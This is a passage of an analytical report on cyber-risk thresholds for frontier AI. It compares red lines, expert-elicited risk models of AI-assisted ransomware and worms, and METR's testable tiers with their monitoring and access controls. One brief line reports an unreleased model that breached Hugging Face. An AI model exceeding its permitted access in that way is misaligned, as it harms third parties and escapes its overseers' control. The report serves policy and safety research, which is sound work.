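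They argue that a company's response plan must include refusing to release the model, because safeguards are often too weak to be the only defence. They point out that food and drug manufacturers aren't the sole judges of whether their products are safe. A threshold shared across the industry would also make refusal easier, since a company that refuses alone may lose customers to a rival.

The article contains no rule for choosing between refusing a release and strengthening safeguards, so it offers no way to judge whether OpenAI was wrong to choose safeguards for Astra. Refusing a release also does little about a model that is dangerous inside the company, like the unreleased one that breached Hugging Face.

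### The case for and against risk thresholds

A risk threshold defines an unacceptable outcome by its likelihood and severity, which avoids vague words like "substantial". Koessler and colleagues see five advantages. First, a company would be limiting harm to society directly, whereas a capability threshold may target an ability that turns out to be harmless. Second, the company could compare cyber and biological risks in the same units and divide its safety budget sensibly between them, although it could do this with risk estimates alone. Third, it would have to act on those estimates. Fourth, it would commit to a limit before it had a finished model to sell. Fifth, regulators could let it find the cheapest safeguards that keep risk below the limit, provided the regulators had the expertise to check the result.

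Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Data on past incidents is scarce, and the available information is split between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. This objection is probably weaker for ordinary cybercrime, which happens every day, than for a catastrophic attack on infrastructure.

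The other objections have partial answers. AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and its developers can't foresee or take responsibility for every use, but a regulator could limit the threshold to large harms from single events. Companies would be tempted to produce low estimates of risk, but regulators could check their figures or have separate assessors each estimate one stage of an attack without judging the total. People will also disagree about how much harm is acceptable, though Koessler and her co-authors see this as a reason to start the discussion early. They disclose that one author's spouse holds equity in a frontier AI company.

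Because risk is hard to estimate, they would let a risk threshold inform a decision but not settle it. Under their method, a company sets the risk threshold, maps the ways a model could contribute to harm, and then looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk becomes too high. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers compare the model with it.

Suppose the limit is an increase of one percentage point in the annual chance of a $1 billion criminal attack (again, the figures are invented). Experts estimate that a model that only speeds up reconnaissance adds 0.3 points, and a model that can carry out a whole intrusion adds two. If either estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the first model adds between 0.1 and 0.9 points and stays within the limit. The second adds between about 0.7 and six points, so it could be on either side of the limit. The estimates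 are good enough to show that the capability threshold belongs between the two models, but they are a poor basis for an automatic decision about the second.

If the experts have misjudged the risk, a capability threshold based on their estimate will be in the wrong place, and even testers who measure the model perfectly won't notice. But setting a capability threshold lets the company make the difficult judgement once, with time for outsiders to examine it, instead of under pressure before each launch. Koessler and colleagues would also use the risk threshold directly, as a check. If a model's estimated risk exceeded it, the company might have to pay for more tests by outsiders, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto.

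No single observation would show that a company had crossed such a threshold. A $1 billion attack might happen even if the chance was low, and ten years without one is weak evidence that the chance was low. The probability of ten years without an attack is about 90% if the annual chance is 1%, and still about 82% if it is 2%. Compliance therefore has to be judged using an estimate that others can inspect.

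### International red lines

Some scientists want governments to prohibit certain outcomes. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five such red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all Turing Award winners. On the second day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

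The cyber red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would prohibit any system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the line, for example through tests or mathematical proofs.

The line concerns what a system can do, so a controlled demonstration would be enough to show that a model had crossed it, even if nobody had lost money. On an ordinary reading, a model has probably crossed it already. OpenAI says that Astra meets its Critical definition, and a model with those abilities could presumably cause serious losses. Anyone who disagrees would have to argue about the meaning of "serious" or "autonomously", which the statement doesn't define. The signatories had wanted methods for testing the red lines to exist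 before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one.

A larger campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began at the United Nations in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. It had more than 200 signatories at its launch, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). Company employees who sign don't commit their employers to the limits. Two non-profits run the campaign: The Future Society and the French centre that contributed to Anterola and colleagues' comparison of company thresholds.

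The campaign gives an example of a cyber red line but endorses no particular wording. The example would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". It would cover at least three abilities:

- Mass deception that lets novices steal login details at scale. A trial could show this if somebody first decided how many stolen accounts count as "at scale".
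- A complete autonomous attack on well-defended critical infrastructure. A tester would need a cyber range that realistically imitates such a system, for instance a power grid.
- The discovery and exploitation of zero-days faster than defenders can patch them. A laboratory can time the model, but only experience outside it shows how quickly thousands of organisations install a patch.

Part of this line is unusually easy to check because it depends on "release". Anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights, even if experts disagree about what the model can do. But a company could keep a very dangerous model for its own use without crossing the line.

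The campaigners reply to sceptics with examples of past treaties. States negotiated limits on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War, and an international body has since overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The comparison supports their claim that rivals can agree when they fear the same disaster. It is weaker on enforcement, because inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile, while a model is a file that people can copy and may also be using to find flaws for a software maker to repair. The campaign reports that offensive cyber capabilities came up independently as a concern at each of its first six workshops, which suggests agreement on what a red line should cover but not on where to set it.

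IDAIS scientists met again in 2026, in London. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that, on current trends, groups with minimal technical skill will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Their priorities included protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on frontier models and improving how those models are evaluated. The warning is a forecast, but it makes it more urgent to define the terms that the Beijing statement left undefined.

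### Yellow and red lines from Shanghai

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, justifies red lines as a precaution. In remarks reproduced in AI Safety in China's *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit*, its chief executive argued that governments urgently need to agree on which risks are intolerable because the future is so uncertain and the stakes are so high. This is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't determine how strict the limit should be. Precaution can also favor a looser limit if defenders need the same model.

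Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory developed a framework in which red lines mark intolerable thresholds and yellow lines are early warnings. The laboratory applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), where it considers risk in the green zone manageable for routine deployment. Cyber offence was one of seven risk areas in that report, and it remained one of five in the February 2026 version, published under the same title (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

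The yellow line puts Berkeley's margin of safety into practice by giving the developer something to do before the model reaches the red line. Under a hypothetical rule, a model might cross the yellow line when it completes half of a simulated attack and the red line when it completes all of it. The warning helps only if there is time between the two crossings. If one model completes a quarter of the attack and its successor completes all of it, the developer learns of both crossings at the same time.

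A test of this kind would also show only part of the danger. The framework identifies risks from the setting in which people use a model, the source of the threat and the abilities that make harm possible. An outside tester can measure the abilities, but the developer knows more about how people use the model, and governments know more about who might attack. A red line can represent intolerable risk only if somebody combines all three kinds of information.

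Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops models, so it is only partly independent. It is an outsider when it assesses another developer's model, though it may have an interest in how its rivals compare. It is in much the same position as OpenAI or Google DeepMind when it applies the lines to its own models. Concordia, a separate organisation, contributed to the framework, but the laboratory produced the 2025 and 2026 assessments itself. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a favourable result for one of the laboratory's own models if they could repeat the tests.

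### Why data cannot settle the acceptable level

Suppose these measurement problems were solved and everyone agreed that a new model would raise the annual chance of an attack that closes a country's hospitals for a week from 2% to 3%. The model would also help software makers repair flaws that now cost businesses $5 billion a year (all figures are invented). Better data could make these estimates more precise, but people would still have to decide how many closed hospitals a given saving is worth. The patients who would bear the risk are also mostly different people from the business owners who would gain, and nobody has asked the patients whether they accept it.

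Koessler and colleagues identify three choices of this kind: how to weigh benefits against harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and whether to err towards blocking safe models or releasing dangerous ones. Industries with far more experience have made these choices differently from one another. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of rules in which the acceptable annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. Some of this difference presumably reflects what each rule covers, but some reflects different attitudes to disaster.

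The Dutch nuclear rule expresses one such attitude as a formula. The annual probability of an accident that kills 10 × *N* people must stay below 10<sup>-5</sup>/*N*<sup>2</sup>. The limit is therefore one in 100,000 for ten deaths and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths, where *N* is 100. A regulator who cared only about the average number of deaths would divide by *N* instead and allow the larger accident a probability of one in 10 million. The Dutch limit is a hundred times stricter because the regulator treats one large disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same total number of deaths, a judgment that no accident record could show to be right or wrong.

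Regulators usually choose an acceptable level of risk in one of three ways, each of which depends on a value judgement. Some look at risks that people already accept, such as driving, but drivers choose to drive and get something in return. Others copy another industry's limit, along with the values behind it. A few compare costs and benefits directly. Maritime regulators, for example, took aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

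The acceptable level of risk can also vary between countries. Raman and colleagues point out that infrastructure damage a rich country could withstand may be catastrophic elsewhere. A company that offers one model worldwide can stay within every country's tolerance only by adopting the strictest one or restricting access by country.

Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute", with no benefit that could justify them, which seems to rule out weighing them against benefits at all. Koessler and colleagues largely resolve the conflict by distinguishing between setting a limit and applying it. In their account, society should always consider benefits when it sets the limit. Other industries' guidance against counting benefits above the limit seems to apply later, when someone judges a particular case. On that reading, a company that reaches the limit can't argue that its new product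 is valuable enough to be an exception.

Both teams think public authorities should take the lead in setting the acceptable level of risk, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Raman and colleagues also cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set intolerable-risk thresholds. Experts can't speak for the public on what risk it should tolerate, and regulators can misjudge this too. But a company that releases a model before there is agreement on a threshold has already accepted some level of risk on everyone else's behalf.

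## Risk models built from expert judgement

Even an agreed risk threshold is of little use until somebody can estimate how close a new model comes to it. Nobody can count the attacks a model will make possible before people have used it, so several groups ask experts instead. The groups split an attack into parts small enough for a specialist to judge, collect a number for each part and combine these into a probability or a sum of money. A company or regulator could compare the result directly with the threshold.

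### A small network for phishing

A Bayesian network is a diagram of the things that affect a risk. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. New evidence about one item then updates the estimates for the others consistently. Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley criticised the yes-or-no cut-offs in company thresholds and proposed using these networks instead. Their case study is about phishing, in which attackers send fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. It divides the threat into measurable variables and shows how they are related, but it doesn't give a final risk estimate.

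A network with two causes is enough to show the calculation, using invented figures. The first cause, with a probability of 0.7, is that a new model writes phishing messages as well as an expert does. The second, with a probability of 0.6, is that email filters are effective, however good the messages are. The possible effect is that next year's phishing losses exceed a limit set by a regulator.

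| Expert-level lures | Effective filters | Chance of this combination | Chance of exceeding the limit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.140 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.2 | 0.084 |
| No | No | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.009 |

The products add up to 0.251, so there is about a one-in-four chance of exceeding the limit. If a trial then confirms that the lures are as good as an expert's, only the first two rows are still possible, and the chance rises to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. A regulator who tolerates a 30% chance would have accepted the model before the trial and rejected it afterwards. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If losses exceed the limit, the chance that the lures were expert-level rises from 0.7 to 0.224/0.251, or about 0.89.

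The calculation assumes that good lures don't weaken the filters. If filters are effective only 40% of the time against expert-level lures, the chance after the trial is 0.38 instead of 0.32. Adding an arrow from lures to filters would account for this, but it would require estimating another probability. The number of estimates grows quickly as causes are added, and an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them. Anyone building a larger network therefore has to decide which connections to leave out.

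### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, the non-profit whose scores for company frameworks appear above, published a larger attempt in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general method. They want it to support statements such as "a model that scores above X on this benchmark will, with 90% confidence, cause expected damage of more than $1 billion a year". Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It has six steps:

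1. Choose the scenarios. The team combined types of attacker, target and method, then kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past, distinct from one another and likely to benefit from AI.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The third factor has parts of its own, which the team took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics.
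3. Estimate every factor for a baseline in which attackers get no significant help from AI.
4. Choose risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the parts of the risk nobody can observe.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task.
6. Combine the answers by computer simulation into a range of estimates for annual harm.

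For the fourth step, the team looked at two dozen benchmarks and kept Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws for which companies had paid researchers a reward. It rejected the others, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model for scoring.

The nine scenarios cover the whole range of attackers on a scale developed at RAND, an American research organisation.

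| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing that diverts a company's invoice payments |
| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Theft of data using bought passwords; phishing for passwords to resell |
| OC3: about ten people with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's services with traffic; ransomware against a smaller company; ransomware against a large one |
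| OC4: a leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a regional electricity utility; sabotage of a major one |
| OC5: the top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a defence contractor |

### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

Murray and colleagues publish only one scenario in full, a ransomware attack on a smaller company with 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a vulnerable web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands payment.

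To estimate the number of such gangs, the team started with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware from its makers. It assumed that 200 were gangs of this size, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those attackers both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of that last group got in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

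The number of attempts was harder to find because criminals rarely disclose failed attacks. The team estimated that each gang made 150 attempts a year based on working capacity, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a gang together. It settled on 200. The last two estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the paper's own figure is 6.4%, which would raise them to about 550 and 625, so the baseline may contain too few attempts.

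The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of nine steps, including 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code and 70% for gaining an administrator's powers. Every step has to succeed. A success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery, plus an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The baseline is then simple multiplication:

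10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The next step is to convert a benchmark score into a level of help for the gang. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, or about 20. The team counted the tasks that Anthropic had not run as failures. It then sorted all 42 tasks in the benchmark's code repository by how long the fastest human team had needed, and assumed that the model could solve the easiest 20. The nearest task that the team had asked about was the 19th, which had taken people 43 minutes, so the team used the estimates for that task.

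BountyBench has no such order of difficulty, so a language model ranked its 47 tasks from easiest to hardest and a human expert checked some of the ranking. The best system the team knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and these ranks add up to 113. The team credited the system with the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would bring the total to 120. Under this strange rule, a system that has solved the 41st task counts as unable to solve the 15th, and one that had solved only the hardest task would count as able to solve the nine easiest. The team admits that the procedure is imperfect.

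The table gives the most likely value of each factor the team re-estimated. The figures with AI come from simulated experts, which are language models playing the part of specialists. The last row repeats the simple multiplication for all three cases.

| Factor | No useful AI | AI of late 2025 | Both benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
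| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining administrator powers | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of reaching other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance that encryption does its damage | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
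| Annual harm by simple multiplication | About $100 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

The total grows about two and a half times between the first two columns, even though no single factor doubles, because the increases multiply. The chance that an attack succeeds rises from 6.4% to about 11%, there are more gangs and more attempts, and each successful attack costs more.

The paper's own totals look different because they come from a simulation. For AI of late 2025, the most likely total is $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million baseline. This doesn't mean the AI makes no difference, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The team fits such a distribution to each quantity and calculates its average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. With invented bounds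 of one and 61 gangs, and ten the most likely number, the average is 17. Multiplying several lopsided quantities widens the gap between the peak and the average. Expected harm is an average, so the peak is the wrong figure to compare with a limit on it.

The middle 90% of the simulated totals for late-2025 AI runs from $8.8 million to $1.7 billion, so the top of the range is almost 200 times the bottom.

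### The human panel

Murray and colleagues collected human estimates of uplift through a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert answered 50 questions, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, then led an online discussion before the experts gave their second and final answers.

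These nine people worked only on the ransomware scenario. Human specialists helped choose all nine scenarios and reviewed the baselines, and one of them checked the simulated experts' figures for implausible values. But for the other eight scenarios, a language model produced every estimate of what AI adds. The paper states this in its limitations, though a reader who sees only the charts could easily miss it.

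The panel agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of gangs or the amount of damage. Its estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks became harder. The team notes that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no fixed upper limit.

The experts' reasons are more informative than the spread of their estimates. Some thought AI would increase the number of gangs by letting newcomers in. Others replied that the main barrier isn't technical, because ransomware makers want affiliates they can trust. They noted that LockBit, once the largest such operation, had asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI could also save a gang a lot of time, but the gang might not attempt more attacks because they would attract attention. One of the biggest disagreements was over whether a model that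 is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Some experts thought these skills used to improve together but no longer do, because companies now train models more heavily on technical problems.

The team also tested whether experts expressed more doubt when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts expressed little more doubt when they disagreed. This doesn't show who was right, since an outlier may know something the others don't.

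A few answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. In a panel of nine, each expert supplies a ninth of the simulated results, so one careless answer can noticeably change the average.

### Simulated experts

The nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, far more than a human panel could supply. SaferAI therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the questions in each of five roles, such as malware specialist and threat analyst. A second round didn't improve the answers, so the team used only one round.

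On the ransomware scenario, where both kinds of estimate exist, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by no more than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline probabilities for most steps were already between 50% and 80%, and anyone who thinks AI helps attackers has to choose a number between the baseline and 100%.

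The simulated experts matched the human panel less well on quantities, often giving lower figures, by up to 70%. Because the model multiplies these factors, two that are each 70% too low make the total 91% too low. The human panel's estimate of how much AI increases total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but SaferAI accepts that its totals for the other scenarios may be systematically too low.

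The simulated experts also broke a rule in their prompt. They were to assume that a model able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones, so its uplift should never be smaller than a less capable model's. But in the ransomware table, the chance of running malicious code drops slightly when the benchmarks are saturated, and the chance that a victim pays falls from 34% to 30%.

The simulated experts' figures imply that late-2025 AI increases expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur's phishing attack. No single factor explains the results across all the scenarios, so a threshold based only on, for example, the chance of success would miss much of the risk.

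In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appears to reduce the harm. One reason the simulated experts gave was that current tools might mislead or slow down a skilled attacker. The estimate can also fall because an expert gives a narrower range, even if they think AI makes more attacks likely. For example, the number of gangs averaged 17, with a most likely value of ten and bounds of one and 61. If a simulated expert says that AI raises the most likely number to 12 but gives bounds of four and 20, the new average is (4 + 48 + 20)/6 = 12. SaferAI found that its simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way, so these two results are poor evidence that AI hinders such attackers.

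### When the benchmark runs out

The method works only while stronger models still score higher than weaker ones on the benchmarks. SaferAI chose Cybench partly because no model was close to solving all of it. In early 2025 the best models solved about 20% of the tasks, and by the autumn Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 55% and 60%. Models have since come close to the maximum score, and once a benchmark is saturated, scores stop rising even if models keep improving.

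SaferAI's scale ends with the hardest task it asked about on each benchmark, so a model that can only just solve those tasks gets the same estimate of harm as a successor that can do far more. In the ransomware scenario, five of the ten factors depend on Cybench, including the chance of reaching other machines and the recovery cost, and the other five depend on BountyBench. If Cybench saturates first, its five factors will stay fixed while the BountyBench factors keep rising. The total will then respond too little to each new model, with no visible sign of the error.

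Replacing the benchmark takes a lot of work, because the experts have to judge what the new tasks mean for every factor, and the first study took weeks or months of their time. A regulator using this method would have to start the next set of estimates well before AI models reached the top of the current benchmark. The estimates at the top of the scale are also the least certain, since the panel was guessing about a kind of AI that nobody had yet seen.

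### GovAI's model of worms

Most of SaferAI's scenarios are attacks that happen often. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI report by Halstead and Righetti (2026), covers a rare but potentially much more destructive kind of attack, in which a worm encrypts, wipes or corrupts data. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself.

Halstead and Righetti's main examples are two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion. Both could have been far worse. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and the makers of NotPetya tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion. Attacks this large matter even if they are unlikely, because a 1% annual chance of another NotPetya adds $100 million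 to expected harm, about as much as SaferAI's entire baseline for ransomware against smaller companies.

The report identifies the main technical bottleneck as what it calls an elite exploit, which works against widely used software, spreads without anyone clicking on anything, and lets the attacker run programs on the victim's machine with high privileges. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published several that the US National Security Agency had developed, and by the end of June other attackers had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya. This comes close to a natural experiment, because the worms followed soon after the exploits suddenly became available. The experts and forecasters GovAI surveyed agreed that developing an elite exploit is much harder than the other parts of the work, in many cases at least ten times harder.

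Other evidence suggests that many people would release a worm if they could. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the major attacks that followed.

GovAI surveyed experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 people in each round. Participants compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Unless told otherwise, they were to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

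GovAI's risk model multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness and the damage. In this model, this ability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Survey respondents also estimated the totals directly. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of the expected damage from all worms rose by a factor of two to five, to tens of billions of dollars. The direct estimates are higher partly because they include every worm in the year, not just the first.

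The authors, experts and superforecasters broadly agreed on the size of the risk. Their agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the respondents had read an earlier version of the report before answering. They also disagreed widely about some parts of the estimate, particularly how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are. People can reach the same total for conflicting reasons, and evidence that changes one part would then make their totals diverge.

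GovAI's scenario is almost a capability threshold. It specifies who the attackers are, how many of them must succeed and how long they have. Amazon's threshold for a "moderately skilled actor" specifies none of these precisely. Halstead and Righetti think their results justify testing for this ability and considering safeguards if it appears. But the test would be hard to run. With 40 hackers, it would take a combined ten years of working time, and if a model just reached the threshold, the organisers would end up with about ten working exploits, each powerful enough for a worm.

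The survey also asked about two ways to reduce the risk: keeping the model on the company's own servers, with safeguards, and giving vetted defenders unrestricted access four months before releasing the model to everyone. The median respondent thought either would help, but opinions on how much varied widely. Some doubted that four months was long enough for defenders, and others expected skilled attackers to get round the safeguards.

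Part of the survey is already out of date. When it began, models were good at finding flaws but weak at turning them into exploits. That changed in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The median expert had expected AI to reach the 25% mark in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They don't think a model has reached the mark yet, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. But they can't rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would reach it without those safeguards.

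### Precision, independence and missing data

A figure such as $102 million comes from a chain of assumptions, although it looks like a measurement. SaferAI argues that a wrong number is easier to correct than a vague word. A specialist who thinks that 40 gangs carry out this attack, not ten, can change that number and see the total quadruple, but can't do much with the claim that the risk is "significant". The team doesn't want anyone to base decisions on its exact figures yet, and recommends using them for comparisons, such as which defences to improve first.

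That is a sensible use, but it doesn't provide a threshold. Knowing that AI increases one risk more than another doesn't show whether either has become intolerable. The ransomware model's range of $8.8 million to $1.7 billion could perhaps show that expected harm is below a limit of $5 billion a year, but not whether it is below a limit of $100 million. Murray and colleagues were more optimistic in the methodology paper, expecting ranges and simulation to allow high-confidence claims about total risk. The simulation includes the experts' uncertainty in the total, but it can't reveal an error that they all share.

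The objection about independence is only partly right. Multiplying the chances of the nine steps would be wrong if each were an average over all victims, because a company that leaves its web application unpatched is probably careless elsewhere too. If the same weakness decided every step, the attack's chance of success could be as high as 50%, the chance of the hardest step, instead of 6.4%. SaferAI avoids this problem in principle by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before. It also ties the steps to benchmark scores, which accounts for some of what they have in common, and draws all the factors in each simulated case from the same expert.

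The remaining weakness is in how the model handles the effects of its four main factors on one another. If AI brings in many inexperienced gangs, the average chance of success should fall, and if attacks become more common, companies will probably spend more on security. The model includes neither effect. SaferAI left out defenders' responses because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster. It also left out the developer's safeguards because determined attackers can currently get round most of them. Both choices raise the estimate, so the model describes the danger from unrestricted access more than that from a well-protected service. The team suggests that later versions multiply the result by the attacker's chance of getting unrestricted access.

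Other gaps lower the risk estimate. The nine scenarios don't cover every existing kind of attack, and they can't include unforeseen ones. The panel also had to allow for very rare, very costly attacks in its ordinary estimates of damage, which people find hard to do. Murray and colleagues think that estimating these extremes separately would be more accurate. They also suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, which is how Koessler and colleagues would express a risk threshold.

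The shortage of data is the hardest problem. Victims hide attacks, criminals don't report failures, and sources disagree even about basic figures. Estimates of the average ransom differ by a factor of five, partly because some surveys ask companies only about their worst incident. SaferAI points out that nuclear power and aviation also began with rough estimates and refined them over decades. But those industries could check their risk models against a steady record of failures in equipment that changed slowly. Ransom payments can more than double or halve in a year, and AI models change even faster.

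In principle, real events could still prove the models wrong. The methodology paper gives the example of a predicted tenfold rise in damage that never shows up in the statistics. A smaller error would be almost impossible to notice, because even if AI increased the harm from this one kind of ransomware from $100 million to $260 million a year, the change would be tiny compared with total cybercrime losses, which run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

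SaferAI prefers controlled trials that compare attackers with and without AI, and relies on expert judgement where trials are too expensive or impossible. Researchers can't recruit a state's best hackers to attack a defence contractor, or test a model that doesn't exist yet. But they could run a trial with ordinary hackers and a current model, and the results could replace some of the panel's guesses about the chance of success. Estimates of the number of criminals and the damage they do would still have to come from other sources.

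## Thresholds tied to test results

A controlled test can show whether a model completes a particular attack under fixed conditions, and a second team can repeat the test to check the result. Some independent groups therefore tie their thresholds to test results, so that assessors don't first have to agree on what "significant" means or estimate how likely a disaster is.

### METR's example tiers

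Jackson and colleagues say in a footnote that METR's tiers of cyber risk draw on common benchmarks and on how reliably attacks succeed. They cite two documents, both templates that a company could adapt into its own safety framework.

The tiers are in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR wrote from the point of view of an imaginary developer, mainly to show how a company might follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An early version had one cyber tier, for a model that could carry out attacks as sophisticated as a state's at no more than the cost of human experts. It described scenarios such as a worm that does $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, but gave no test score that would show a model had reached the tier. METR also warned that scores on the two benchmarks it suggested had no clear connection to real-world harm.

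In August 2025, METR replaced the comparison to states with a threshold that testers could measure. A model would reach the tier if it had a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The November version added a tier at 40 hours. Jackson and colleagues don't say which version they used, but only the November version has more than one cyber tier.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
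|---|---|---|
| Test result | 50% reliability on eight-hour challenges | 50% reliability on 40-hour challenges |
| Before development | Security that stops most attackers from stealing the weights | Security against sophisticated state attackers; a warning to government cybersecurity agencies |
| Before internal use | No cyber-specific requirement | Full abilities only for vetted teams; isolated test systems; logs of all use |
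| Before release | Identity checks for advanced cyber use; monitoring; training to refuse and filters | Background checks; real-time monitoring; usage limits; a presumption against open weights |

METR doesn't claim that these measures would make the risk acceptable, and it says it wouldn't recommend this template if no regulation required one. The tiers are better read as an example of a measurable threshold than as a limit METR defends.

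The eight-hour test for Tier 1 also omits part of the tier's definition. The tier is meant for attacks that cost no more than hiring human experts, but the test sets no limit on cost. A model that needed $100,000 of computing to solve each challenge would count as reaching the tier, although few criminals would pay that much for a day's work.

The other document, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for companies whose models are well behind the leaders. Such a company could rely on cheap tests until one of its models reached any of a set of cut-offs, and would then have to start thorough testing. The benchmark threshold in Berkeley's footnote comes from this template, which suggests using eyeballvul, a test of whether models can find flaws in real software, but leaves the cut-off for each company to fill in. It suggests setting the cut-off well below the scores of two older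 Claude models, which were about 13% and 14%.

### The Last Ones

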